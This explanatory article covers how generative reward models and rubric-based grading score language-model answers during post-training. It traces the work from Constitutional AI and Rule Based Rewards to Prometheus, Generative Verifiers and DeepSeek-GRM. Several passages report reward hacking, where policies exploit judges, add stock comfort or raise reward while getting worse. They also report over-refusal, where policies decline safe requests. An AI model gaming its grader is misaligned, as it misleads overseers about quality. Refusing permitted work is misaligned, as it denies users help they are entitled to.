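# Generative reward models trained on rubric data, and why rubric-based grading spread in the post-training of language models

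## How a model's answers are scored during post-training

A generative reward model is a language model that grades another language model's answers by writing a judgment, usually reasoning followed by a verdict or a score. A short program turns the verdict into a number, which becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. Since about 2025, developers have increasingly given the grading model a rubric, a written list of criteria for the task, often with a separate rubric for every prompt.

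Post-training covers everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text. A model that can only predict text makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes an example from one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name, then a jumble about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and it can improve only as far as those answers are scored accurately.

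### Policy, reward and GRPO

Researchers call the model under training the policy. The term comes from older work on control problems, where a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, and the whole answer usually counts as one action. The reward is a single number for that answer. In each round of training, the policy answers a batch of prompts, a scorer assigns the rewards, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Most training recipes also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model, because a policy that moves too far can earn higher rewards while its answers get worse.

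A bare reward is hard to learn from. A score of 0.7 may be outstanding on a difficult prompt and feeble on an easy one, so the optimizer needs some idea of what to expect. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the older standard algorithm, gets that expectation from an additional large network that learns to predict rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without the extra network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training on mathematics problems, and most of the work on rubrics uses it. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, the scorer gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

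$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes an answer more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. Every token (a word or a piece of one) in an answer receives the same advantage, so the good and bad sentences in it are reinforced or discouraged together. Clipping limits how much any one update can change these probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 answers per question, and Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

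Because the formula compares answers only with others in the same group, adding a constant to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. (*OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.) When answers to a prompt score almost alike, the standard deviation is small, and Lambert points out that dividing by it magnifies slight differences. The variant Dr. GRPO drops the division for this reason, but its updates are weaker on hard prompts where only one or two answers succeed.

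### Where the reward comes from

GRPO is indifferent to the origin of the numbers. For some years they came mostly from a scalar reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number with no explanation. Its training data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the one that a person liked better. The usual way to fit the network relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden strength and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference in strength. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r_\theta$ for the network's score. Then

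$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the network scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, it gives the human label a probability of 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer two points higher instead, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is larger. Only the difference between the two scores enters the loss, so a score of 3.1 has no meaning on its own.

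A preference label records which answer someone preferred but not why, so the reward model has to infer the reason from thousands of examples, and it can infer the wrong one. Gunjal and colleagues list answer length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases among the superficial features that such models pick up. A developer who wants to change what the model rewards has to collect new comparisons or relabel the old ones.

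When a task has a checkable result, a program can supply the reward instead. It runs unit tests on code, or compares the final number in a solution with the known answer, and returns 1 or 0. This is called a verifiable reward. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe credits verifiable rewards with much of the recent progress in reasoning, because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned network, so developers can train against it for longer and on more data. But the method works only in mathematics, code and a few similar fields where a program can check the answer, which excludes tasks such as giving advice to a worried parent.

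A judge, which is a language model that grades answers, has no such restriction. Lambert reproduces a well-known set of instructions for one, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Under these instructions, the model compares two answers on qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, briefly explains the comparison, and ends with a fixed code for "A is better", "B is better" or a tie. It must disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. A program then only has to find the code. Any capable model can judge this way without further training. Lambert's use of "generative reward model" includes such models, although many authors reserve the term for models trained as judges.

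Judges vary widely in how much they write. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes generative reward models as writing a critique first and deriving the score from it. In the version that writes the least, which *GRAM* (2025) compares with scalar reward models, the model reads both answers and predicts a single label token. The reward is the probability it assigns to that label, a number between 0 and 1. This requires no new output layer because language models already predict tokens.

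A developer can read a written judgment and can change the standard by editing the judge's instructions. But a written judgment takes more computing than a scalar score, since the judge has to generate text for every answer. Judges also have biases. Wolfe lists a preference for answers in a certain position, for longer answers and for answers the judge itself produced, along with poor grading of problems the judge could not solve.

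### Rubrics and the ways of applying them

A judge instructed only to reward helpful answers must interpret "helpful" each time it scores one. A rubric specifies more of what to reward in advance. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of evaluation criteria, $\mathcal{R}(x) = \{c_1, \dots, c_K\}$, where the $x$ indicates that the criteria can depend on the prompt. In the simplest scheme, each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of the answer, with a weight for its importance.

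A rubric breaks the question of how good an answer is into smaller questions, which differ widely in how much judgment they need. Lambert prints a rubric for a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. The first criterion is that the answer include exactly five artifacts, which a grader can check by counting. A later criterion is that the language be engaging and stimulate curiosity, and two careful readers could easily disagree about that.

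Gunjal and colleagues observe that a verifiable reward is a special case of this scheme, a rubric with one criterion of weight one and a program in place of the judge. This is a fair description of the arithmetic, but a judge reading prose is less reliable than a program, and reliability is the main reason to use a program.

A judge can apply a rubric to one answer at a time or to two answers side by side. Grading one answer yields a score that GRPO can use directly. Comparing two yields only a preference, which the trainer has to convert into a score, for example by counting how many of the other answers to the same prompt an answer beats. Two separate scores are easy to convert into a preference, or a tie if they are equal. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that reads the prompt, the rubric and both answers, and predicts which answer is better.

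Grading setups also differ in how many criteria the judge receives at once. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, distinguish per-criterion judging, where each criterion is sent to the judge in a separate request, from whole-rubric judging, where the judge receives the full list and still returns one verdict per criterion. Researchers often recommend separate requests because of the halo effect, long familiar from human raters, in which a good impression on one point raises the ratings on the others. The number of requests then grows with the number of criteria, though Rao and Callison-Burch found that the cost grows far less. They compared ordinary language-model judges with cheaper classifiers in both modes. Accuracy shifted somewhat between the modes, but their main conclusions held in both.

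Whole-rubric judging is easy to confuse with a looser procedure that Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. Aggregation turns verdicts on single criteria into one reward. Explicit aggregation does this with a formula that anyone can inspect. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the answer and the whole weighted list of criteria, weighs the criteria internally, and gives one overall score without separate verdicts.

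### From verdicts to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that handles both desired and undesired criteria. Desired criteria have positive weights and undesired ones have negative weights. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it does not. The reward is

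$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns points for each desired criterion it meets and each undesired one it avoids. Dividing the total by the sum of the absolute values of the weights keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a toddler's fever. An imaginary rubric gives +10 for naming the warning signs of serious illness, +7 for advising plenty of fluids, +5 for explaining when to see a doctor, and −8 for recommending aspirin, which doctors advise against for young children. The absolute weights add up to 30. The policy writes four answers, and the judge grades all of them correctly.

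| Answer | Warning signs (+10) | Fluids (+7) | When to see a doctor (+5) | Recommends aspirin (−8) | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | no | 23/30 | 0.28 |
| B | yes | yes | yes | yes | 22/30 | 0.16 |
| C | no | no | no | no | 8/30 | −1.60 |
| D | yes | yes | yes | no | 30/30 | 1.16 |

The average reward is 20.75/30 and the standard deviation is about 7.98/30, which gives the advantages in the last column. (This standard deviation divides by the number of answers, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Some software divides by one less than that number, which shrinks all four advantages by about 13% and leaves their signs alone.)

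Answer B tells the parent to give aspirin, yet its advantage is positive. Training applies that advantage to every token in the answer, so it makes all of B more probable, including the sentence about aspirin. The judge made no mistake, but the rubric's weights let 22 points of sound advice outweigh one dangerous recommendation, and C's score is low enough to pull the average below B's. If C were replaced with a second copy of D, the average would rise to 26.25/30 and B's advantage would drop from 0.16 to about −1.13.

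One should not read too much into a single update. D's push is more than seven times as strong as B's, and B will tend to fall below the average as the policy improves and answers like C become rare, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Changing the aspirin weight from −8 to −10 would put B below the average in this group by a quarter of a point out of 32, but B could still be above the average in another group. A veto rule, which cancels the reward of any answer that fails a critical criterion, would prevent that.

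C's 8 points also look odd. C met no desired criterion and earned them by not mentioning aspirin, so a blank answer would earn them too. This is harmless under GRPO, as a comparison with another formula shows. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write long researched reports, subtracts the penalties and divides by the positive weights only. The four answers would then score 15/22, 14/22, 0 and 22/22. Each numerator is 8 lower than before and the denominator is the same for all four, so the advantages are identical. The choice of formula would matter for an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing by 22 instead of 30 widens the gaps between answers. *DR Tulu* also lets its judge award half marks, which the fever rubric does not.

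Real setups resemble the example but are larger. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a run in which a judge with 8 billion parameters answered yes or no on each criterion, and a formula combined the verdicts using absolute rubric weights. GRPO used the resulting scores to train a policy half the judge's size on science questions. Such a judge will sometimes be wrong, and the policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors or gaps in the rubric. Researchers call this reward hacking.

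### What "trained on rubric data" can mean

In the fever example, training changed only the policy, while the rubric and the judge stayed fixed. The same was true in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, where two existing OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, wrote the rubrics and a third, GPT-4o-mini, did the grading, all without further training. The phrase "trained on rubric data" therefore doesn't specify which model was trained, and it has at least three meanings when it refers to a model meant to help with grading.

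A generative reward model trained on rubric data can be either a judge that learned to apply rubrics or a generator that learned to write them. The judge's training examples contain a prompt, a rubric, one or two answers and the correct verdict, which the model learns to reach. The generator receives only the prompt and has to produce criteria that would separate good answers from bad ones. Liu and colleagues trained both kinds on one dataset. Each entry holds a prompt, a better answer, a worse answer and a rubric written by an existing language model that had been given both answers. One copy of a small open model learned to reproduce the rubric from the prompt alone, and another learned to use the rubric to identify the better answer. For a new prompt, the generator writes a rubric and the judge uses it to compare the answers. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the verdict alone does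 not show whether the rubric was bad or the judge misapplied a good one.

The remaining use describes a policy that trains on rubric-scored tasks and also serves as the judge of its own answers. Developers may train its grading directly by rewarding verdicts that agree with human labels. This arrangement is attractive because the model can grade using what it learns about medicine or law while answering questions. It also makes progress harder to measure. A rising average reward at least means that the answers have changed if the judge is fixed, but if the judge is changing too, the rise could come from more generous grading. Developers need an outside check to tell the difference.

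## 2022 to 2024: written principles and judges that explain their scores

Rubric-based reinforcement learning combines two lines of work that developed mostly separately. Safety researchers wanted to train models using written rules, because human ratings were slow to collect and hard to control. Researchers who compared chatbots wanted a language model to grade the responses and explain its grades.

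### Sixteen principles in place of harm labels

In 2022, training an assistant to be harmless usually meant using a scalar reward model and tens of thousands of crowdworkers' comparisons. Anthropic was unhappy with the assistant it had trained this way. Its crowdworkers had favored evasive answers to harmful requests, so the assistant learned to evade them, and after one objectionable question it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. There were also too many labels for anyone to read them all and work out what they taught. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept the human labels for helpfulness but replaced the labels for harm with 16 short principles in plain English.

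The plan required a language model that could pick the less harmful of two answers. Bai and colleagues tested this on 438 comparisons, about half of them newly written to be harder than an existing set. Larger models did much better when they reasoned before choosing. The trend suggested that future models with more than 52 billion parameters would be competitive with preference models trained on human feedback.

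Training had two stages. In the first, a model answered a harmful request, criticized its answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. It did this four times per prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another language model judged the pair by one principle, also drawn at random. Under a typical principle, the better answer was the less harmful one, and the one a wise, ethical and polite person would be more likely to give. The judge's probabilities for answers "A" and "B" became the label, so if it gave "A" a probability of 70%, the label for "A" was 70%. The researchers mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a preference model on the mixture, and used that model's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

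The principles therefore shaped the labels, but the policy still trained on a single unexplained score from a scalar model. The principles were also chosen without regard to the prompt. Shan and Shao treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object, differing in how much their criteria depend on the prompt. A constitution's criteria don't depend on the prompt at all.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human harm labels, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison somewhat favored the new assistant, though, because Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The human labels used to train the other model dated from before that instruction.

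Two problems in this work came up again with later judges. First, policies that trained for too long became harsh, or ended their answers to most hostile prompts with stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This was an early case of a policy exploiting an AI judge's preferences. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help and required no new human labels. Second, when the judge reasoned before choosing, it usually settled on one option and gave it a probability of nearly 100%. Policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers got better behavior by clamping every probability to between 40% and 60%, but this discarded most of the information in the judge's confidence.

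### Yes-or-no propositions with fitted weights

An instruction to choose the less harmful answer leaves the judge to decide what counts as harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, considered this too loose for a deployed product, where a company has to specify which requests the model should refuse and how. Loose instructions had also failed with human annotators. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators favored answers that gave users in distress a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users in other countries.

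Mu and colleagues' method, Rule Based Rewards, first sorts requests by the kind of response they should get. A request for malware calls for a hard refusal, meaning a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A user who expresses a wish to self-harm should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges the person's emotional state but declines to provide methods. Everything else calls for compliance, including questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. For each type, a set of rules ranks answers by which propositions are true of them. A proposition is a yes-or-no statement about the answer, such as that it contains a short apology, refuses, criticizes the user's morals, or provides at least part of what the user asked for. A proposition can count in an answer's favor under one type and against it under another.

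A language model grades the propositions, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature of the answer. The OpenAI team had noticed that language models were more accurate on narrow questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when rating an answer against a whole policy. Even narrow questions needed a capable grader. On 518 answers that the researchers labeled by hand to tune the grading prompts, the largest model was right 94% of the time and the smallest 44%, below the 50% expected from random yes-or-no guesses.

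The total reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ adds the rules to an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

$R_{\text{rm}}$ is a scalar reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness. Each feature $\phi_i$ is either the probability that one proposition is true or the probability that the answer belongs to a broader class such as "ideal" or "disallowed". There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the type of response.

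The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ to examples. For each training prompt, a language model wrote four answers of known quality. When the right response was a refusal, these might be one perfect refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgmental tone, and one answer with the forbidden content. For every pair in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$, the fitting procedure minimizes a hinge loss:

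$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

The loss is zero only when the better answer leads by at least one point. If the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to working malware and 0.5 to a polite refusal, the rules must favor the refusal by at least 2.5 points. The fitted weights therefore depend on the particular helpfulness model and correct its scores only as far as needed. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

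Fitting the weights also addresses the weakness in the fever example, where hand-picked weights let sound advice outweigh a recommendation of aspirin. A developer can rank a few sample answers and fit the weights to match that ranking. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand, the policy generally refused safe requests more often, although it was sometimes also safer.

They trained three large policies with PPO: one on helpfulness data alone, one that also used human safety labels, and one with Rule Based Rewards. Researchers on the team then graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. In a separate test, Llama Guard 2, an automatic safety classifier, checked answers to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. All figures are percentages.

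| Policy | No disallowed content, human graders | Safe requests not refused, human graders | F1 of the two | No disallowed content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 85.7 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 | 98.8 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 95.2 |

The policy trained on human labels refused about 15% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the policy trained with Rule Based Rewards. But it was also the safest of the three on both tests. On the WildChat prompts, Llama Guard 2 flagged nearly 5% of the answers from the Rule Based Rewards policy and just over 1% of those from the human-label policy. Rule Based Rewards had the highest F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two human-graded columns and gives equal weight to avoiding needless refusals and avoiding disallowed content. A developer who cared much more about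 one of them could reasonably prefer a different policy.

The history of the human-label policy is better evidence for the method than the F1 score. The policy's first version refused every safe request in the evaluation set. The annotators had followed instructions, but only a third of the safe prompts had an example of a refusal rated badly, so the reward model never learned that refusing them was wrong. These labels made up 1% of the reward model's data. The researchers fixed them by adding refusals by hand, and the table shows the fixed version. Rules applied directly during training don't pass through a preference dataset, so this kind of imbalance can't distort them.

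Mu and colleagues were cautious about extending the method beyond refusals, which suit it because their desired features are explicit and easy to check. They expected rules to be much harder to define for a subjective task such as writing a good essay, and suggested using human preference data for qualities like overall coherence and rules for specifics such as avoiding slang. Two years later, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) combined the broad principles of 2022 with explicit weights by deriving rubric items from Claude's published constitution.

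### GPT-4 as a grader of chatbots

The practice of having a language model explain its grades came from evaluation. By 2023 there were many chatbots to compare, but standard multiple-choice tests could not distinguish a chatbot that people liked from the base model it was built on. Human comparisons could, but they were slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could replace the human judges. They wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare the answers in pairs.

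GPT-4 agreed with human judges about as often as humans agreed with each other. With ties excluded, the rates were 85% and 81%. With ties included, they fell to 66% and 63% for the first part of each question, where random choices would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with humans ranged from about 70% when the two models being compared were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. The lower agreement on close matches is a drawback for reinforcement learning, where the judge has to compare answers that all come from one policy and tend to be close in quality.

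When participants disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. Participants called GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. The experiment can't show whether the explanations were often right or just persuasive.

Zheng and colleagues also measured the weaknesses of judges that Wolfe lists:

- **Position.** They gave each judge two similar answers, then swapped the order. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first.
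- **Length.** They padded 23 answers that contained lists by adding a reworded copy of every item. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.
- **Self-preference.** GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave its own 25% more. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers considered the data too thin for a conclusion.
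- **Mathematics.** GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, even on some problems that it could solve when asked separately, because the answer in front of it led it astray.

A simple remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order of the answers, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. For mathematics, asking the judge to solve the problem before grading cut the failures to 6 in 20, though it often copied the mistake in the answer it was grading. Having it solve the problem in a separate request, then giving it that solution as a reference, cut them to 3 in 20. Like a rubric, a reference sets part of the standard before the judge sees the answer.

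A judge that writes its own reference answer first can still struggle with difficult comparisons. *JudgeBench* (2024) assembled pairs of responses that were hard to judge and tested a GPT-4o judge that worked this way. The judge scored 57%, a little better than guessing.

### Prometheus and custom score rubrics

Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their judge combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict. A user who wanted to know whether an answer was suitable for a child, or formal enough to send to a boss, needed a judge that could apply the user's own standard. GPT-4 could do this, but OpenAI could change the model without notice, and grading a moderately large experiment could cost over $2,000. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained an open model to grade answers by standards that users supply.

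Unlike the checklists that became common later, a rubric in this work describes a single quality and what an answer must be like to earn each score from 1 to 5. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics, and GPT-4 expanded the set to 1,000, using four of the originals at a time as examples. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions, and for each instruction it wrote five answers, one deserving each score, with feedback explaining the score. The resulting dataset has 20,000 instructions, each with a reference answer that would earn a 5, and 100,000 graded answers.

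The researchers asked GPT-4 to write each of these answers to merit a chosen score, such as 2, and recorded that score instead of having GPT-4 grade the finished answer. This keeps the scores evenly spread, so a judge can't do well by always guessing 3, but it assumes that GPT-4 can deliberately write poor answers when asked.

Kim and colleagues built Prometheus by fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat, an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, to write the feedback and then the score. On 45 answers, each with its own rubric, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. In 59% of comparisons, human readers preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's. They faulted GPT-4's feedback mainly for being vague and Prometheus's for being too critical.

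The sample had only forty-five answers, and none involved coding or mathematics. Larger tests, which used GPT-4's scores as the standard, gave less favorable results. Prometheus had a correlation of 0.86 with the intended scores on new instructions that were built the same way as the training data but came with unseen rubrics. On three outside benchmarks, its correlation fell to about 0.47, while that of an older version of GPT-4 stayed between 0.79 and 0.86. Much of what Prometheus had learned was specific to the kind of text it trained on.

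The researchers also retrained a smaller version with parts of the data removed. Its correlation on unseen rubrics fell from 0.85 to 0.75 without the rubric, 0.67 without the written feedback, and 0.63 without the reference answer. The reference answer thus helped this judge more than the rubric did, partly because the instructions suited their rubrics and so already revealed part of the criterion.

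Prometheus could also pick the better of two answers by scoring each separately. It agreed with people on 79% of pairs in a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 74% for the model it started from and 89% for GPT-4. Kim and colleagues suggested that a generative model might therefore serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, but left this to future work. Other groups built judges in the same period. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several, including M-Prometheus, a multilingual successor to Prometheus.

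### Reading a reward from the word "Yes"

Prometheus's output is a whole number from 1 to 5, so many answers tie. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, obtained a finer score. Their judge reads a mathematics problem and a proposed solution, checks the solution step by step in writing, and then answers the question of whether it is correct with "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability the model gives to "Yes". Because one chain of reasoning can go wrong, the judge writes $K$ of them, $v_1, \dots, v_K$, and the score is the average:

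$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_k)$$

Zhang and colleagues used $K = 32$ chains. Averaging the chains' scores also restores some of the graded confidence that Bai and colleagues lost when their judge reasoned. Each chain may give "Yes" a probability near 0 or 1, but if 20 of the 32 probabilities are near 1 and the rest are near 0, the average is about 0.6.

In one problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The proposed solution treats $10 as the full price of the pair and arrives at $8, but the correct price is $16. A scalar verifier, trained to output the probability of correctness directly, gave the solution a score of 0.999. The generative verifier recalculated the price and gave the solution 0.0015.

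A model needs examples to learn to write such checks. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, wrote the examples by comparing each solution with a correct one, and the researchers kept the checks that reached the right verdict. Filtering by verdict without providing a correct solution worked less well, because there are only two possible verdicts and a muddled explanation reaches the right one half the time.

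The main test was best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions and the verifier picks one. On abstract algebra questions, a single attempt was correct 37.9% of the time. Choosing among 32 attempts raised this to 50.0% with the scalar verifier and 53.5% with the generative one. Most of the gain from 37.9% to 53.5% reported in the paper's abstract therefore comes from having a trained verifier of either kind. The generative verifier's advantage was clearer on competition mathematics, where it matched the scalar verifier's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions, although it wrote up to 32 checks for each. The written reasoning accounts for most of the benefit, since a version that answered "Yes" or "No" immediately did about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better.

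Training the verifier to both solve problems and check solutions made it better at each task than training on that task alone. Fine-tuned Gemma models, which are small open models from Google, judged solutions better than the larger Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was only prompted.

### Preferences on familiar and unfamiliar data

Most chatbot answers can only be judged better or worse, unlike mathematics solutions, which are right or wrong. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained judges on preference pairs in *Generative Reward Models* and compared them with Bradley-Terry models, the standard scalar reward models. All the models started from the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama.

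Their best judge was trained on its own explanations. It compared two answers many times, and the researchers sorted its explanations by whether the verdict matched the human or dataset label. They then applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The better text was an explanation that ended in the right verdict. Training the judge only to imitate the successful explanations barely improved it.

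On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a general dataset of the kind the models had trained on, the DPO judge scored 73.9%, level with the Bradley-Terry model. The untrained judge scored 67.8% with reasoning and 52.3% without it. On RewardBench, a separate benchmark, the DPO judge scored 81.9%, and the best model trained without reasoning scored 78.9%.

A second experiment trained the models on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. The Bradley-Terry model did better on familiar data, scoring about 94% against the DPO judge's 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, however, it fell below 50%, while the DPO judge scored 87.2%. A score below 50% is worse than chance, which means that the features the Bradley-Terry model had learned to reward were associated with the worse answers on the new problems. The DPO judge became slightly less accurate on RewardBench's other categories,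 where it scored 75.0%, three points below the untrained judge.

The source of the explanations also mattered. In one variant, the judge learned to imitate justifications written by a model that had seen the correct verdict. This judge matched the DPO judge on familiar data but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspected that the justifications differed too much from what the judge would write on its own. That may not be the full explanation, since Zhang and colleagues' verifiers also learned from another model's text and generalized well to harder mathematics. But that model compared each solution with a correct one, which forced it to look for the error, while a model that knows only which answer won can make up a reason.

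### Why criteria for each prompt came later

In one example from Mahan and colleagues, a user asks for the names of two ocean species. One answer names a dolphin and a shark, and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge, given general instructions about helpfulness and depth, preferred the longer list. The DPO judge took into account that the user had asked for two. A rubric containing the criterion "names exactly two species" would have made this requirement explicit for either judge, but these experiments used the same criteria for every prompt.

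By the end of 2024, few researchers had run reinforcement learning on criteria written for each prompt. Rule Based Rewards came closest, with one set of rules for each of three types of response. Prometheus accepted any rubric, but Kim and colleagues used it only to evaluate finished answers. In Wolfe's account, researchers gradually made their judges' instructions more specific, first writing them for a field, then for a task and finally for a single prompt, and no single paper introduced rubrics.

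One obstacle was the manual work required. Mu and colleagues had to tune the prompts for their propositions by hand and check them against labeled answers, which was practical for a few dozen propositions about refusals but not for thousands of unrelated questions. Another was that nobody knew how accurate these judges would remain when a policy trained against them. Mahan and colleagues measured accuracy on fixed pairs of answers and left reward hacking to future work, as Zhang and colleagues did with reinforcement learning. Accuracy on fixed pairs is a separate measurement from the quality of the resulting policy, a distinction that *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) traces to several papers from 2024 and 2025. As late as March 2025, *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) described the use of generative verifiers in reinforcement learning across varied subjects as "largely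 underexplored". Within weeks, DeepSeek-GRM appeared, a judge that *ConsistRM* (2026) describes as learning through reinforcement learning to write its own evaluation rules.

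## First half of 2025: judges that reason, and rubrics written by experts

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a model could improve with verifiable rewards alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained from a base model using GRPO and two rewards, one for a correct result and one for placing the reasoning between the required tags. On AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model was weaker at writing and open-ended questions, which these rewards didn't cover, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

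### DeepSeek's case against learned rewards

DeepSeek used no learned reward model on reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining a reward model also takes a lot of computing and complicates the rest of training. Relying on programs to grade answers limited the tasks available for training. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, for example, because their correctness is difficult to determine.

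For the finished assistant, DeepSeek-R1, the company did need learned rewards. It trained one scalar reward model for helpfulness, on 66,000 preference pairs labeled by its earlier model DeepSeek-V3, and another for safety. The last phase of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the final 400. When DeepSeek trained against the helpfulness model for longer, the reward kept rising while the policy got worse at problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

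The last phase still greatly improved ordinary conversation. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, and its score on Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3, while most mathematics and coding scores changed much less. Both chat benchmarks use a GPT-4 model as the judge, and DeepSeek-V3 had labeled the preference pairs using a prompt in Arena-Hard's format. Part of the gain may therefore come from the policy learning to produce answers that language-model judges rate highly.

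DeepSeek concluded that scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing was still an open problem, and hoped that someone would build a robust reward model for them.

### How DeepSeek-GRM reaches a score

Three months later, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University proposed DeepSeek-GRM, a judge for general use, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. The main version started from Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters.

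The researchers wanted a judge that would improve when given more compute per answer. A scalar reward model returns the same number for the same answer every time, so running it again adds nothing. A judge that writes out its reasoning can reason differently on each run, and a program can combine the results. The researchers also wanted one format for scoring a single answer, a pair or a longer list, which ruled out a judge that can only pick the better of two.

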